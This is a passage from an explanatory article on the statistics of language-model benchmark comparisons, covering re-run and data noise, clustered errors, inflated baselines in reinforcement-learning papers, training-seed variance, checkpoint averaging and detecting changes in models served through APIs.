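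The marks for individual questions give a better estimate from the same five runs, because they provide hundreds of small measurements instead of five totals. Wang's method finds the share of correct answers, p, for each question, averages p(1 − p) over the questions and multiplies the result by K / (K − 1), which is 5/4 for five runs. Dividing by N, the number of questions, and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of a run's score. The method assumes that the random changes on different questions are independent. If the five totals vary much more than it predicts, something such as a server problem may have affected many questions in the same run.

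### More runs or more questions?

The nine-run answer covers only re-run noise. With nine runs each, the re-run part of the standard error is 1.5 × √(2/9), or 0.71 points. If the team wants to draw a conclusion about similar questions outside the benchmark, it has to add data noise. Suppose the paired data standard error is 0.67 points. Independent errors combine as squares, so the total is

√(0.71² + 0.67²) = 0.97 points

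A measured two-point gain now has a z-score of about 2.05, which is barely significant. The power to detect a true two-point gain falls from 80% to about 54%, so the experiment would miss nearly half of such gains.

Adding runs is an inefficient way to get back to 80% power here, because the team would need about 75 runs of each checkpoint. Even with unlimited runs, the data standard error would still be 0.67 points, and the smallest gain the team could detect with 80% power would be 1.9 points. But if the team could find another 500 questions of the same kind, nine runs of each checkpoint on all 1,000 would give about 83% power. That takes 9,000 answers per checkpoint, compared with 37,500 for 75 runs of the original benchmark.

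If new questions are available and cost no more to run than repeats, they are generally the better use of a fixed number of answers, because they reduce both kinds of noise. But good questions are often expensive to write, and the benchmark may be fixed. For a benchmark with 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, Miller calculates that going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. With the same assumptions, unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6. Miller assumes that the two models' success rates have a correlation of 0.5. Neighbouring checkpoints may be more alike, which would make smaller gaps detectable.

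A team can also calculate how many questions it would have needed to detect the gap it measured. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends this as a check on the benchmark's size. In the toy example, where 24 of 200 marks changed, detecting a two-point gap with 80% power from one run of each checkpoint would take about 2,350 questions. The paper stresses that having fewer questions than required doesn't mean the two models are equally good.

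### When data noise can be ignored

Data noise is irrelevant if the team cares only about the questions in the test, such as a list of known bugs that must not return. Re-run noise still matters, because the team sees only a few of the replies each checkpoint might give. In the example with nine runs each, leaving out data noise raises the z-score from 2.05 to 2.8, so the evidence is stronger for a claim about these 500 questions than for one about similar questions.

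A team can also leave data noise out of the calculation if it has measured that noise and found it very small compared with re-run noise. But re-run noise shrinks as more runs are added, so data noise may no longer be negligible after many runs.

Neither kind of noise determines whether a gain is large enough to matter. Wang describes two models with success rates of 60% and 61% on every question. With enough runs, this one-point difference becomes highly statistically significant, and so would a difference of a tenth of a point. A team should decide in advance how large a gain would justify replacing the old checkpoint.

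### Repeats are not new questions

Nine runs of the same 500 questions give less information than one run of 4,500 different questions. If the checkpoint in the example has an accuracy of 50%, the standard error of its score is 1.7 points. Treating all 4,500 answers as independent would give 0.7 points, which is too low because every run uses the same questions. Miller's solution is to average the runs for each question first and then calculate the standard error from the 500 averages.

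*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers planned their experiment as if every pair of results were independent, then ran 36 tasks 13 times. They later calculated the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of results in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. At 12.4, 468 pairs of results were equivalent to only about 38 independent pairs, hardly more than the number of tasks. The researchers conclude that statistical power would have increased with more tasks but not with more repeats.

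Different questions can form groups too. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each maths problem. When the 100 problems in a test came from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals did not widen to match and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

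Grouping reduces precision much more on some benchmarks than on others. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 software projects, but tasks from the same project are much less alike than variants of a maths problem. Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects were about as informative as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error of a model's score was three times the ordinary one. The same method can be used to compare two checkpoints by applying it to the differences between their marks on each question. Taking differences cancels some of the shared difficulty, but the differences can still be correlated if the new checkpoint has improved on only a few templates or passages.

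Clustered methods need enough groups to work well. In Qiu's tests, resampling whole groups worked well with 50 templates, but with ten, its 95% intervals covered the true score only 85% of the time. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from other data and using it to widen the ordinary intervals. For SWE-bench Verified, the published results of ten earlier systems were enough to estimate ρ.

### Best runs and repeated checks

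Reporting only the best of several runs makes noise look like a gain. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran the same agent configuration 23 times on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use. The average was 69.4%, but individual runs ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, partly because the judge varied too. A developer who published only the best run would overstate the average by more than seven points.

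The effect is smaller with fewer runs and a steadier benchmark, but it doesn't disappear. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the best of five runs will be about 1.7 points above the average. A team that compares the best of five new runs with a single old run will therefore see an average gain of about 1.7 points even if the two checkpoints are equally good.

Checking the result after every run and stopping as soon as it becomes significant can also produce a false gain, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level, the overall false alarm rate is about 14%. The simplest solution is to fix the number of runs in advance. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) develops tests that allow a check after every complete run while controlling the overall error rate.

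Testing many checkpoints also produces false positives. If a team compares 20 checkpoints with the old one and none of them is different, on average one will still appear significantly different at the 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered methods to any number of models and adds a correction for multiple comparisons. Such corrections make small differences harder to detect. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) makes 78 comparisons, and the strictest correction raises its smallest detectable difference from 2.80 to 4.26 standard errors. A benchmark would need about 2.3 times as many tasks to detect differences as small as it could without the correction.

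### Overlapping error bars

Many charts show a separate error bar for each model, and readers often assume that overlapping bars mean no significant difference. Suppose the old checkpoint scores 60% on 500 questions and the new one scores 64%. Their 95% intervals, 55.7% to 64.3% and 59.8% to 68.2%, overlap considerably.

If the team knows the correlation between the two sets of marks, Miller's formula gives the standard error of the gap:

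√(SE_old² + SE_new² − 2 × correlation × SE_old × SE_new)

With a correlation of 0.7, the standard error is 1.7 points and the z-score is 2.4, so the difference is significant even though the error bars overlap. Error bars that show only re-run noise can lead to the opposite mistake. After many runs, they may be narrow and far apart even though the gap is too small to be convincing evidence of a difference on other questions. A chart should therefore state which kinds of noise its error bars include, and a comparison should report an interval for the gap itself.

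### Small tests

The z-scores and 1.96 limits above rely on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. This approximation can fail on small benchmarks. If a checkpoint answers all 20 questions in a test correctly, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the checkpoint could still get similar questions wrong.

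Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the approximation on simulated benchmarks whose true scores they knew. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

For one checkpoint's score, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an alternative formula for proportions. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. In the paired comparisons of two models, only the Bayesian methods had the right coverage on small tests. These methods start with a broad range of possible success rates for both models and use the marks to narrow it.

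The choice of test can change whether an improvement is statistically significant. Suppose a new checkpoint solves five more problems than the old one on a 30-problem maths test and fails none that the old one solved. The normal approximation gives a z-score of 2.4 and a p-value of 0.014. An exact McNemar test, the paired test used in *The Date You Didn't Set*, uses only the five problems whose results changed. If each result was equally likely to change in either direction, the probability that all five would change in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)^5, or 0.0625, which is not significant at the 5% level. Exact tests tend to be conservative, so the evidence may be slightly stronger than this suggests, but five changed answers from one run are still weak evidence.

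Researchers disagree somewhat about when to stop using the normal approximation. Miller considers it suitable for benchmarks with many questions, and Wang argues that with 100 questions its errors matter only for extreme results. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works well with thousands of questions but decline to name a minimum, because it depends on the benchmark. They note that the better methods take almost no compute compared with running the model, so a team with a few hundred questions or fewer has little reason to risk using the approximation.

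## When does a score gain survive re-evaluation, retraining and later checkpoints?

A careful statistical test can't fix a comparison between scores from different set-ups. This problem was common in early 2025, when many research groups reported large gains in mathematics from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by strengthening those of its own answers that earn a reward. The groups used different harnesses, temperatures and numbers of runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-ran many of the groups' models on a common set-up to see how much of the gains remained.

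### Published models on a common set-up

Hochlehnert and colleagues first measured the effect of the seed alone. They ran nine models 20 times each at a temperature of 0.8, and scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, which has 30 problems, and up to 13 on AMC'23, a competition test with 40. The paper reports these figures as standard deviations. But the standard deviation of a score on 30 independent pass-or-fail answers can't exceed √(0.25 / 30), or about 9 points, so the 15 is more likely a range. Either way, a single run is a poor measure of a model on so small a test, and the paper recommends at least ten runs.

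In the main comparison, every model ran on the same type of GPU with the same harness, inference engine and answer checker. Each model took the small tests ten times and the larger ones three times. Each used its own chat template and its best sampling settings, because identical settings might have suited some models better than others.

The table shows average scores for a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and for four models that other groups trained from it with reinforcement learning. The standard deviation across runs is in brackets.

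| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% (4.8) | 22.3% (5.2) | 84.9% (0.3) |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% (6.0) | 21.3% (4.2) | 85.1% (0.8) |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% (5.5) | 24.0% (6.4) | 86.6% (1.9) |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% (4.3) | 27.0% (3.7) | 87.9% (1.2) |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% (6.6) | 30.3% (4.3) | 87.8% (1.0) |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks, but in the re-evaluation none of the three Open-RS models was significantly better than the starting model. DeepScaleR's gain held up, with scores about eight points higher than the starting model's on both AIME tests. That difference is more than three standard errors if re-run noise is the only source of uncertainty.

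STILL-3 is harder to judge. Hochlehnert and colleagues report no significant improvement, but STILL-3's six-point gain on AIME'24 is about 2.6 standard errors by the same calculation, so the model is probably somewhat better on those 30 problems. But the gain shrank to 1.7 points on AIME'25, and one apparent success among six benchmarks is weak evidence. The paper's opening chart also makes such gains look less certain than they are, because it compares averages with the spread of single runs, and the average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as one run.

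Reinforcement learning had a larger effect on models that had not already learned to reason at length. Oat-Zero, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 79.4% on MATH500, compared with 64.3% for the starting model. On AIME'25, however, it scored 8.8% and the starting model 8.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this pattern as overfitting to older benchmarks. Open Reasoner Zero scored 15.7% on AIME'25, compared with 7.3% for Qwen's own instruction-trained model of the same size, and also beat that model on four of the other five benchmarks.

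Gains from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example solutions, held up more consistently. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 7.3% on AIME'25, while OpenThinker, a fine-tuned version, scored 26.0% and its successor OpenThinker2 scored 41.0%. But OpenThinker2 did worse than OpenThinker on benchmarks its developers had not reported, scoring 81.6% on MATH500 compared with OpenThinker's 88.3%.

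These results don't establish that fine-tuning is the better method. The fine-tuned models learned from long solutions written by larger reasoning models. The starting model in the table had already learned from such solutions, so reinforcement learning had less to add.

### How a low baseline creates a gain

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the official Qwen results or with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers had reported much lower scores for the untrained model than these sources had. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in a better evaluation.

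The likely causes are familiar ones, such as the wrong answer format, a poor extractor, an unsuitable temperature or a short token limit. If they cost the untrained model more points than the trained one, they inflate the gain:

claimed gain = real gain + points the old checkpoint lost − points the new checkpoint lost

The best-known case is *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. Random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1. Graphcore Research's summary of the paper notes that the untrained model scored 49.4% in the paper but 64.3% in other evaluations, a difference of about 15 points.

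Adding the claimed gains to 49.4% gives final scores of 70.8% with random rewards and 78.5% with correct ones. Measured from the higher baseline, the gains would be 6.5 and 14.2 points. Chandak and colleagues also quote a 16.4-point gain from rewarding only the answer's format, which would shrink to 1.5 points.

This subtraction assumes that the paper's set-up didn't lower the trained model's score. If a better set-up would have raised that score by 15 points too, the full 21.4-point gain was real. The true gain could be anywhere from 6.5 to 21.4 points, and running both checkpoints on the better set-up would measure it. Chandak and colleagues only compared published numbers, but they ask researchers to release their trained weights and individual replies so that others can run this test. Their analysis shows that the papers' evidence was too weak to establish the size of the gains, but it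 doesn't prove that the training had no effect.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team's follow-up to its disputed paper, reports that the findings hold with several prompts. It also reports that replacing the untrained Qwen model's default prompt with meaningless placeholder text raised its MATH-500 score by 19.4%, apparently meaning percentage points. Adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." raised it by 15.0. Changing the prompt could therefore raise the score nearly as much as training with random rewards, which supports the argument that much of the gain was available without changing the weights.

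The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* still reports the gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points. It attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping, which limits how much one training update can change the model. Clipping can strengthen habits the model already has, even if the rewards carry no information. One such habit in Qwen's maths models is reasoning in the style of code, which may be why the sentence about Python helped.

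*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the cause of gains from such rewards as unsettled. One explanation is that the model had seen the test during its original training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Another explanation is that strong models can improve under poor rewards whatever their family. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

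Results on a newer test and from other model families showed that the Qwen model's gain on MATH-500 is weak evidence of better mathematical ability in general. Re-running the Qwen checkpoints would not have revealed this, because the trained model may well beat the untrained one on MATH-500 every time.

### A baseline can also be badly trained

A baseline can be too low even when the evaluation is correct. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) investigated several new methods that mix supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The methods' developers had reported better results than the standard approach of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

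The fine-tuned baselines in the comparison were trained with software that had two bugs. To save memory, training software often splits a batch of examples into parts, computes an adjustment for each part, and adds up the adjustments before changing the weights. In one configuration of DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, a bug let only the first part's adjustment reach the weights. The other bug gave too much influence to parts of the batch with few words. Limozin and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each combination of fixes.

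| Fine-tuning software | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3% |
| Second bug fixed | 49.1% |
| DeepSpeed bug fixed | 53.4% |
| Both bugs fixed | 54.0% |
| Separate software without the bugs | 53.8% |

The last two rows agree, which is good evidence that the bugs caused the low scores. With a sound baseline, the standard approach averaged 57.0% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 53.2% for the best published mixed method. On Llama-3.1-8B, it led by 22.2 points.

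The evidence against the mixed methods has some gaps. Limozin and colleagues retrained only two of them, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers. On three benchmarks outside maths, the best mixed method still led, 62.5% to 59.9%. But the earlier claim of an advantage in maths doesn't survive. An identity control could not have caught the error, because the buggy baseline really did perform that badly.

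Other claims about reinforcement learning have passed stricter tests. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) used a common training recipe with GRPO. This method has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that do better than the group's average. With training questions drawn at random, GRPO raised overall accuracy by 7.76 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 10.25 points for Llama-3.1-8B (95% interval 7.75 to 12.33).

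The researchers then tried eight published methods for refining GRPO by selecting or weighting the training questions on the Qwen model. None was clearly better than random selection, since every interval for the difference included zero. They stress that this doesn't prove the methods are equivalent, and longer training or other settings might reveal a difference. The large gain from GRPO itself did survive in these tests.

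### One training run may be lucky

Training noise can change which of two training methods scores higher, and re-running a checkpoint can't measure it. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with Cue-GRPO, a variant that gives more credit to unusual correct solutions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each method, changing the seed, and tested the resulting models on AIME problems.

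| Training seed | Cue-GRPO's lead, pass@1 | Cue-GRPO's lead, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 (the main experiment) | +1.0 points | +4.4 points |
| 7 | −0.1 points | +3.4 points |
| 123 | −0.5 points | +2.3 points |

In the main experiment, Cue-GRPO appears to improve a model's first answer, but the other two seeds show the opposite, and the average lead is only about 0.1 points. The gain in pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, appears with all three seeds and is a more plausible effect for a method that rewards variety.

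*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) isolates training noise by retraining one recipe and changing only the seed, which sets some of the initial weights and the order of the data. With greedy decoding on a fixed benchmark, the variation between the retrained models was about twice the sampling error that evaluators usually report. The researchers had previously attributed any difference between two recipes to the recipes themselves, which assumes that this variation is zero.

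Some training methods are far less stable than that. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained a model to click a particular item on a screen. An earlier draft reported that the model had failed in all 14 attempts and concluded that the method couldn't teach this skill. Repeating the training with five seeds gave success rates of 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%, so the paper withdrew the claim. It estimates that, with this much variation, comparing one training run per method would favor the worse method 33 to 44% of the time if the real improvement were 7.7 points. Even a real gain of 20 points would look like a loss in at least a quarter of such comparisons.

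Repeating the evaluation is a poor substitute for repeating the training. Suppose each method's checkpoints have true scores that vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each evaluation run adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If a team trains two methods once each, the measured gap between them has a standard error of at least 2 × √2, or 2.8 points, even with unlimited evaluation runs. Training each method three times and evaluating each checkpoint once reduces the standard error to 2.0 points. Training usually costs much more than evaluation, however, so adding training runs isn't always the better choice.

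*Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares a new method, VEP-RL, with an established one, DAPO, by training Qwen3.5-9B with each method on the same three seeds. VEP-RL led by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points on the average of 14 benchmarks. Treating each pair of training runs as one observation gives a mean gain of 3.15 points, with a 95% interval from 1.64 to 4.65. The interval is wide even though the three gains are similar, because three observations give a poor estimate of the spread. The result applies to one base model and those 14 benchmarks.

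### Neighbouring checkpoints as a cheaper guide

Few teams can afford to train a large model several times to measure how much its scores vary, so *Signal and Noise* estimates this variation from the checkpoints that a team saves anyway. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one small model's training, its score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, varied over a range of 1.7 points. A team comparing two of these checkpoints could find a gain or a loss depending on which ones it chose.

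The paper defines a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of a model's last few checkpoints divided by their mean score. Its signal is the gap between the best and worst of a group of similar models, also divided by the mean. Suppose the models in a group average 50% and range from 44% to 56%, and the last checkpoints of one model have a standard deviation of 2 points:

signal = 12 / 50 = 0.24

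noise = 2 / 50 = 0.04

signal-to-noise ratio = 0.24 / 0.04 = 6

To test whether the last few checkpoints are a good guide to training noise, the researchers trained 20 one-billion-parameter models. Ten differed only in their random initial weights and ten only in data order. If a benchmark's scores varied more across the final checkpoints, they also tended to vary more across the retrained models. A straight-line fit between the two measures had an R-squared (the share of variation explained) of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. Variation across the final checkpoints had an R-squared of 0.95 with variation between checkpoints over a whole training run.

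Because these correlations are strong, we can use final checkpoints to identify the benchmarks on which training luck matters most. The two kinds of variation may still differ in size, since two quantities can be perfectly correlated when one is always twice the other. The experiment covered the initial training of small models, so the relationship may be different for reinforcement learning on large ones.

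Ordinary error bars can leave out the noise between checkpoints. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the statistical error from the choice of questions is small, but scores still jump from one checkpoint to the next.

The researchers then tested whether a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio predicts how often it leads to good decisions. Developers often train small models on two datasets, then use the dataset that scored better to train a large model. The researchers call the share of these choices that turn out right "decision accuracy". Neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well, but their ratio explained about 63% of the differences in decision accuracy between benchmarks.

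Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. On most individual benchmarks, decision accuracy changed by less than one point, and on a few it fell slightly. Averaging also helped predict the final ranking from models still in training.

Changing the measure had a much larger effect on some benchmarks. Bits-per-byte measures how well a model predicts the text of the correct answer, so it can show gradual progress before the model answers more questions correctly. On Minerva MATH, switching from exact answers to bits-per-byte raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.9 to 88.6 and decision accuracy from 51% to 90%. But most users care about the accuracy of a model's written answers, so bits-per-byte is more useful for choosing a training recipe than for deciding which finished checkpoint to release.

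Averaging can't correct a constant bias in the evaluation. Qian and colleagues reported two opposing rankings of Norwegian models. The model trained on the web dataset MADLAD-400 came first in one and last in the other, while two models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top. Smoother training curves would have made both rankings look more convincing, even though they contradict each other.

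Choosing the checkpoint with the best benchmark score inflates the result, just as reporting only the best of several runs does. *DyJR* (2026) tested checkpoints every 80 training steps without a separate set of questions for choosing among them, and acknowledges that this can inflate its results. Its comparison is equivalent to using step 240 for every method, so no method gets a luckier choice than another. A team can also choose the checkpoint on one set of questions and report its score on another.

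### Unstable weights and unstable measurement

A training curve can fluctuate because the weights are better at one checkpoint than at the next, or because the evaluation scored two equally good checkpoints differently. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) addresses these causes separately.

One way to reduce random variation in the weights is to average those of the last few checkpoints and evaluate the merged model. Training continues from the latest unmerged checkpoint, so merging doesn't affect it. If each checkpoint's weights were an ideal set plus independent random error, merging five would reduce the variance of that error to a fifth. Because neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, their errors may be correlated and the real reduction smaller.

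To steady the measurement on maths and coding tasks, they replace a single answer with pass@16, estimated from many sampled answers. They judged both changes by whether later checkpoints scored higher than earlier ones. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of checkpoint pairs in the expected order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 if scores always rise and about 0 if they fluctuate at random. These are the results for their largest model:

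| Evaluation method | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint, one answer | 0.863 | 0.788 | 0.378 | 0.579 | 0.652 |
| Five merged checkpoints, one answer | 0.910 | 0.874 | 0.310 | 0.839 | 0.733 |
| One checkpoint, pass@16 | 0.871 | 0.850 | 0.374 | 0.794 | 0.722 |
| Both changes | 0.926 | 0.895 | 0.631 | 0.778 | 0.808 |

Using both changes together raised the share of checkpoint pairs in the expected order from about 83% with the original method to about 90%. Each change helped on average, and the combination helped more, which suggests that both the weights and the measurement were unstable. However, merging made HumanEval less steady for this model, and in a separate test it lowered the tau for MMLU from 0.248 to 0.200. For a medium-sized model, the combination lowered the tau for MATH from 0.663 to 0.617.

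Both changes also alter what the score means. A merged model has different weights from any checkpoint the team saved, so its score describes a stretch of training. A team that plans to release the latest checkpoint still has to test it separately. A gain in pass@16 may not extend to the first attempt, as Cue-GRPO's results show for pass@256. To measure first-attempt performance, a team can average many single attempts instead.

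### Five checkpoints instead of one

Wang's work on the three kinds of noise gives an example with two training runs, A and B, that began from the same checkpoint. It plots their scores on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified as training progressed. With one attempt per task, B's curve was above A's throughout.

Every point on both curves comes from the same 500 tasks, so the separation between the curves is less convincing than it looks. If those tasks happened to suit B, B would lead at every step, and readers couldn't tell from the chart because a training curve shows re-run noise but not data noise.

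Wang therefore used the bootstrap to test how the result might change with other tasks. When the analysis treated the two sets of scores as unrelated, A came out ahead in many of the resampled sets. Comparing the runs task by task gave B's lead a z-score of 1.7 (p ≈ 0.09). Wang then averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints and repeated the comparison, which raised the z-score to 3.5 (p ≈ 0.0005).

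The size of this increase fits Wang's estimate that data noise was about a sixth of re-run noise in this comparison. If re-run noise is 1 unit, the total standard error is √(1 + 1/36) = 1.01 units with one checkpoint and √(1/5 + 1/36) = 0.48 units with five. If B's real lead was about the same at all five checkpoints, the z-score should rise by a factor of 2.1, from 1.7 to about 3.6.

Because data noise was so small here, the original curves showed fairly reliably which run was ahead. Wang argues that nobody could tell from the curves alone that they were reliable. On a benchmark with more data noise, equally clear curves could be misleading, and averaging over more checkpoints would help much less.

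Evaluating five neighbouring checkpoints once each takes the same compute as evaluating one checkpoint five times, and the average also smooths out differences between the checkpoints. But the team learns less about any one of them. If training is still improving the model quickly, the average will also lag behind the latest checkpoint.

The z-score of 3.5 is strong evidence that run B was ahead of run A at this stage of training, both on these 500 tasks and on similar ones. It is weaker evidence that B's training method is better, because all five of B's checkpoints come from one run, and a lucky order of training data could have raised all their scores. To test the method, a team would have to train both versions from the shared starting checkpoint several times with different seeds.

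### Which experiment supports which claim

A team can start from the claim it wants to make and work out what it has to repeat.

| Claim | What to repeat | Uncertainty to include |
|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint is better on this test | Evaluation runs of both checkpoints on the same questions | Re-run noise |
| This checkpoint is better on questions like these | The same runs, compared question by question, with more questions if possible | Re-run noise and data noise |
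| This training run is ahead at this stage | Evaluations of several neighbouring checkpoints from both runs | The above, plus variation between checkpoints |
| This training method is better | Training runs of both methods, with a sound baseline | The above, plus variation between training runs |

All four claims need an evaluation that treats both models fairly, because adding checkpoints or training runs doesn't remove a constant error.

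Moving from the first claim to the second can change a result. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, mentions an evaluation whose ranking changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500. New questions are especially useful if the model may have seen the old ones, so DeepScaleR's eight-point gain on AIME'25 is more persuasive than a gain on AIME'24 alone. But the re-evaluation tested one released checkpoint, so it can't show how often DeepScaleR's training recipe would work.

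For the fourth claim, each training run counts as one observation. If a team trains each method three times and evaluates every checkpoint ten times, it has three observations per method, not 30. The claim also applies only to the models the team trained. Random rewards might have raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 with every seed, so a team that tested only that model could have concluded that the method works in general. The results on Llama and OLMo2 contradict that conclusion.

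## Can re-runs tell whether a model behind an API has changed?

DeepScaleR's weights are public, so anyone can download the same checkpoint and test it again. But many of the strongest models are available only through an API, which lets a program send prompts to a company's servers and receive replies. An outside evaluator can't check which weights produced a reply, what number format they were in, which other requests shared the batch, or whether the company added hidden instructions (a system prompt). Of the 200 inference engines that Pape and colleagues surveyed, 51 were managed platforms, all of them proprietary, so users can't inspect their code either.

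Repeating a benchmark through an API therefore tests the whole service. If the score moves by more than re-run noise can explain, something has changed in the service or in the evaluator's own software, but the score alone isn't enough to determine what.

### What a model name proves

Unlike a hash, an API model name is only the provider's label for a service. Some names refer to a dated snapshot, while others are movable labels that the provider can point at a newer version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same movable name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the tests.

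A second model may also write part of a reply. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some science questions set off Claude Fable 5's safeguards for biology or cybersecurity, and Claude Opus 4.8 then took over partway through the task. The service recorded the switch in a separate log event, so anyone who saved only the replies would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The evaluators therefore reported separate results for tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone.

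Anthropic also gave Fable 5 hidden safeguards for requests about developing frontier language models. According to the company's announcement, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, these could alter the prompt, the model's internal calculations or a small set of added weights, and would affect about 0.03% of traffic. They would hardly change scores on an ordinary benchmark, but a benchmark of AI research tasks could contain many of the affected requests. Anthropic later replaced the hidden safeguards with visible switches to Opus 4.8, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

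### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had become worse. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered these versions as separate snapshots, so they were known to differ, and the dispute was over whether the newer GPT-4 was less capable.

The table combines GPT-4's results from the paper's first version and its later revision.

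| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (primes only, first version) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Is this number prime? (primes and composites, revision) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that passes exactly as the model returned it | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removing extra text (revision) | 52% | 70% |

The first row comes from the original abstract by Chen and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, concluded that all the versions were equally bad at this task, although the scores look like a collapse in mathematical ability. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed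 "composite". Even when a model appeared to reason, it typically listed the possible divisors and then rejected them all without doing any division.

On the revised test, which includes composites, the June version scored 51.1%, about what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. The March version scored 84.0%, which is too high to fit the claim that it was only guessing. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with any factor below 30, so their test had no even numbers or multiples of three, which are easier to recognise as composite. The June version had also largely stopped following the instruction to think step by step, and Chen and colleagues attribute part of the drop to this.

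The coding result depended on formatting. Chen and colleagues submitted GPT-4's answers to 50 easy programming problems directly to an online judge. The June version had started putting triple quotation marks around its code, as chat windows require for display, and these made the code invalid. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the paper had not evaluated whether the code itself was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text in a revision, the June version scored 18 points higher than the earlier version instead of 42 points lower. With only 50 problems, that gain has a z-score of about 1.9 if we treat the two versions' results as independent, which is borderline evidence that the model had improved.

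Formatting could also make a model appear to improve. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. This was partly because the software around the model couldn't read the March version's replies, even when they contained the right answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a model can do with a suitable prompt, from behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt. Fine-tuning can change behaviour a great deal while leaving most capabilities intact. In slides from October 2023, they summarised their finding as no evidence of lost capability, with slightly different prompts needed to bring it out. The 10% score is still the relevant one for a customer whose program runs GPT-4's code automatically and stops working after an update.

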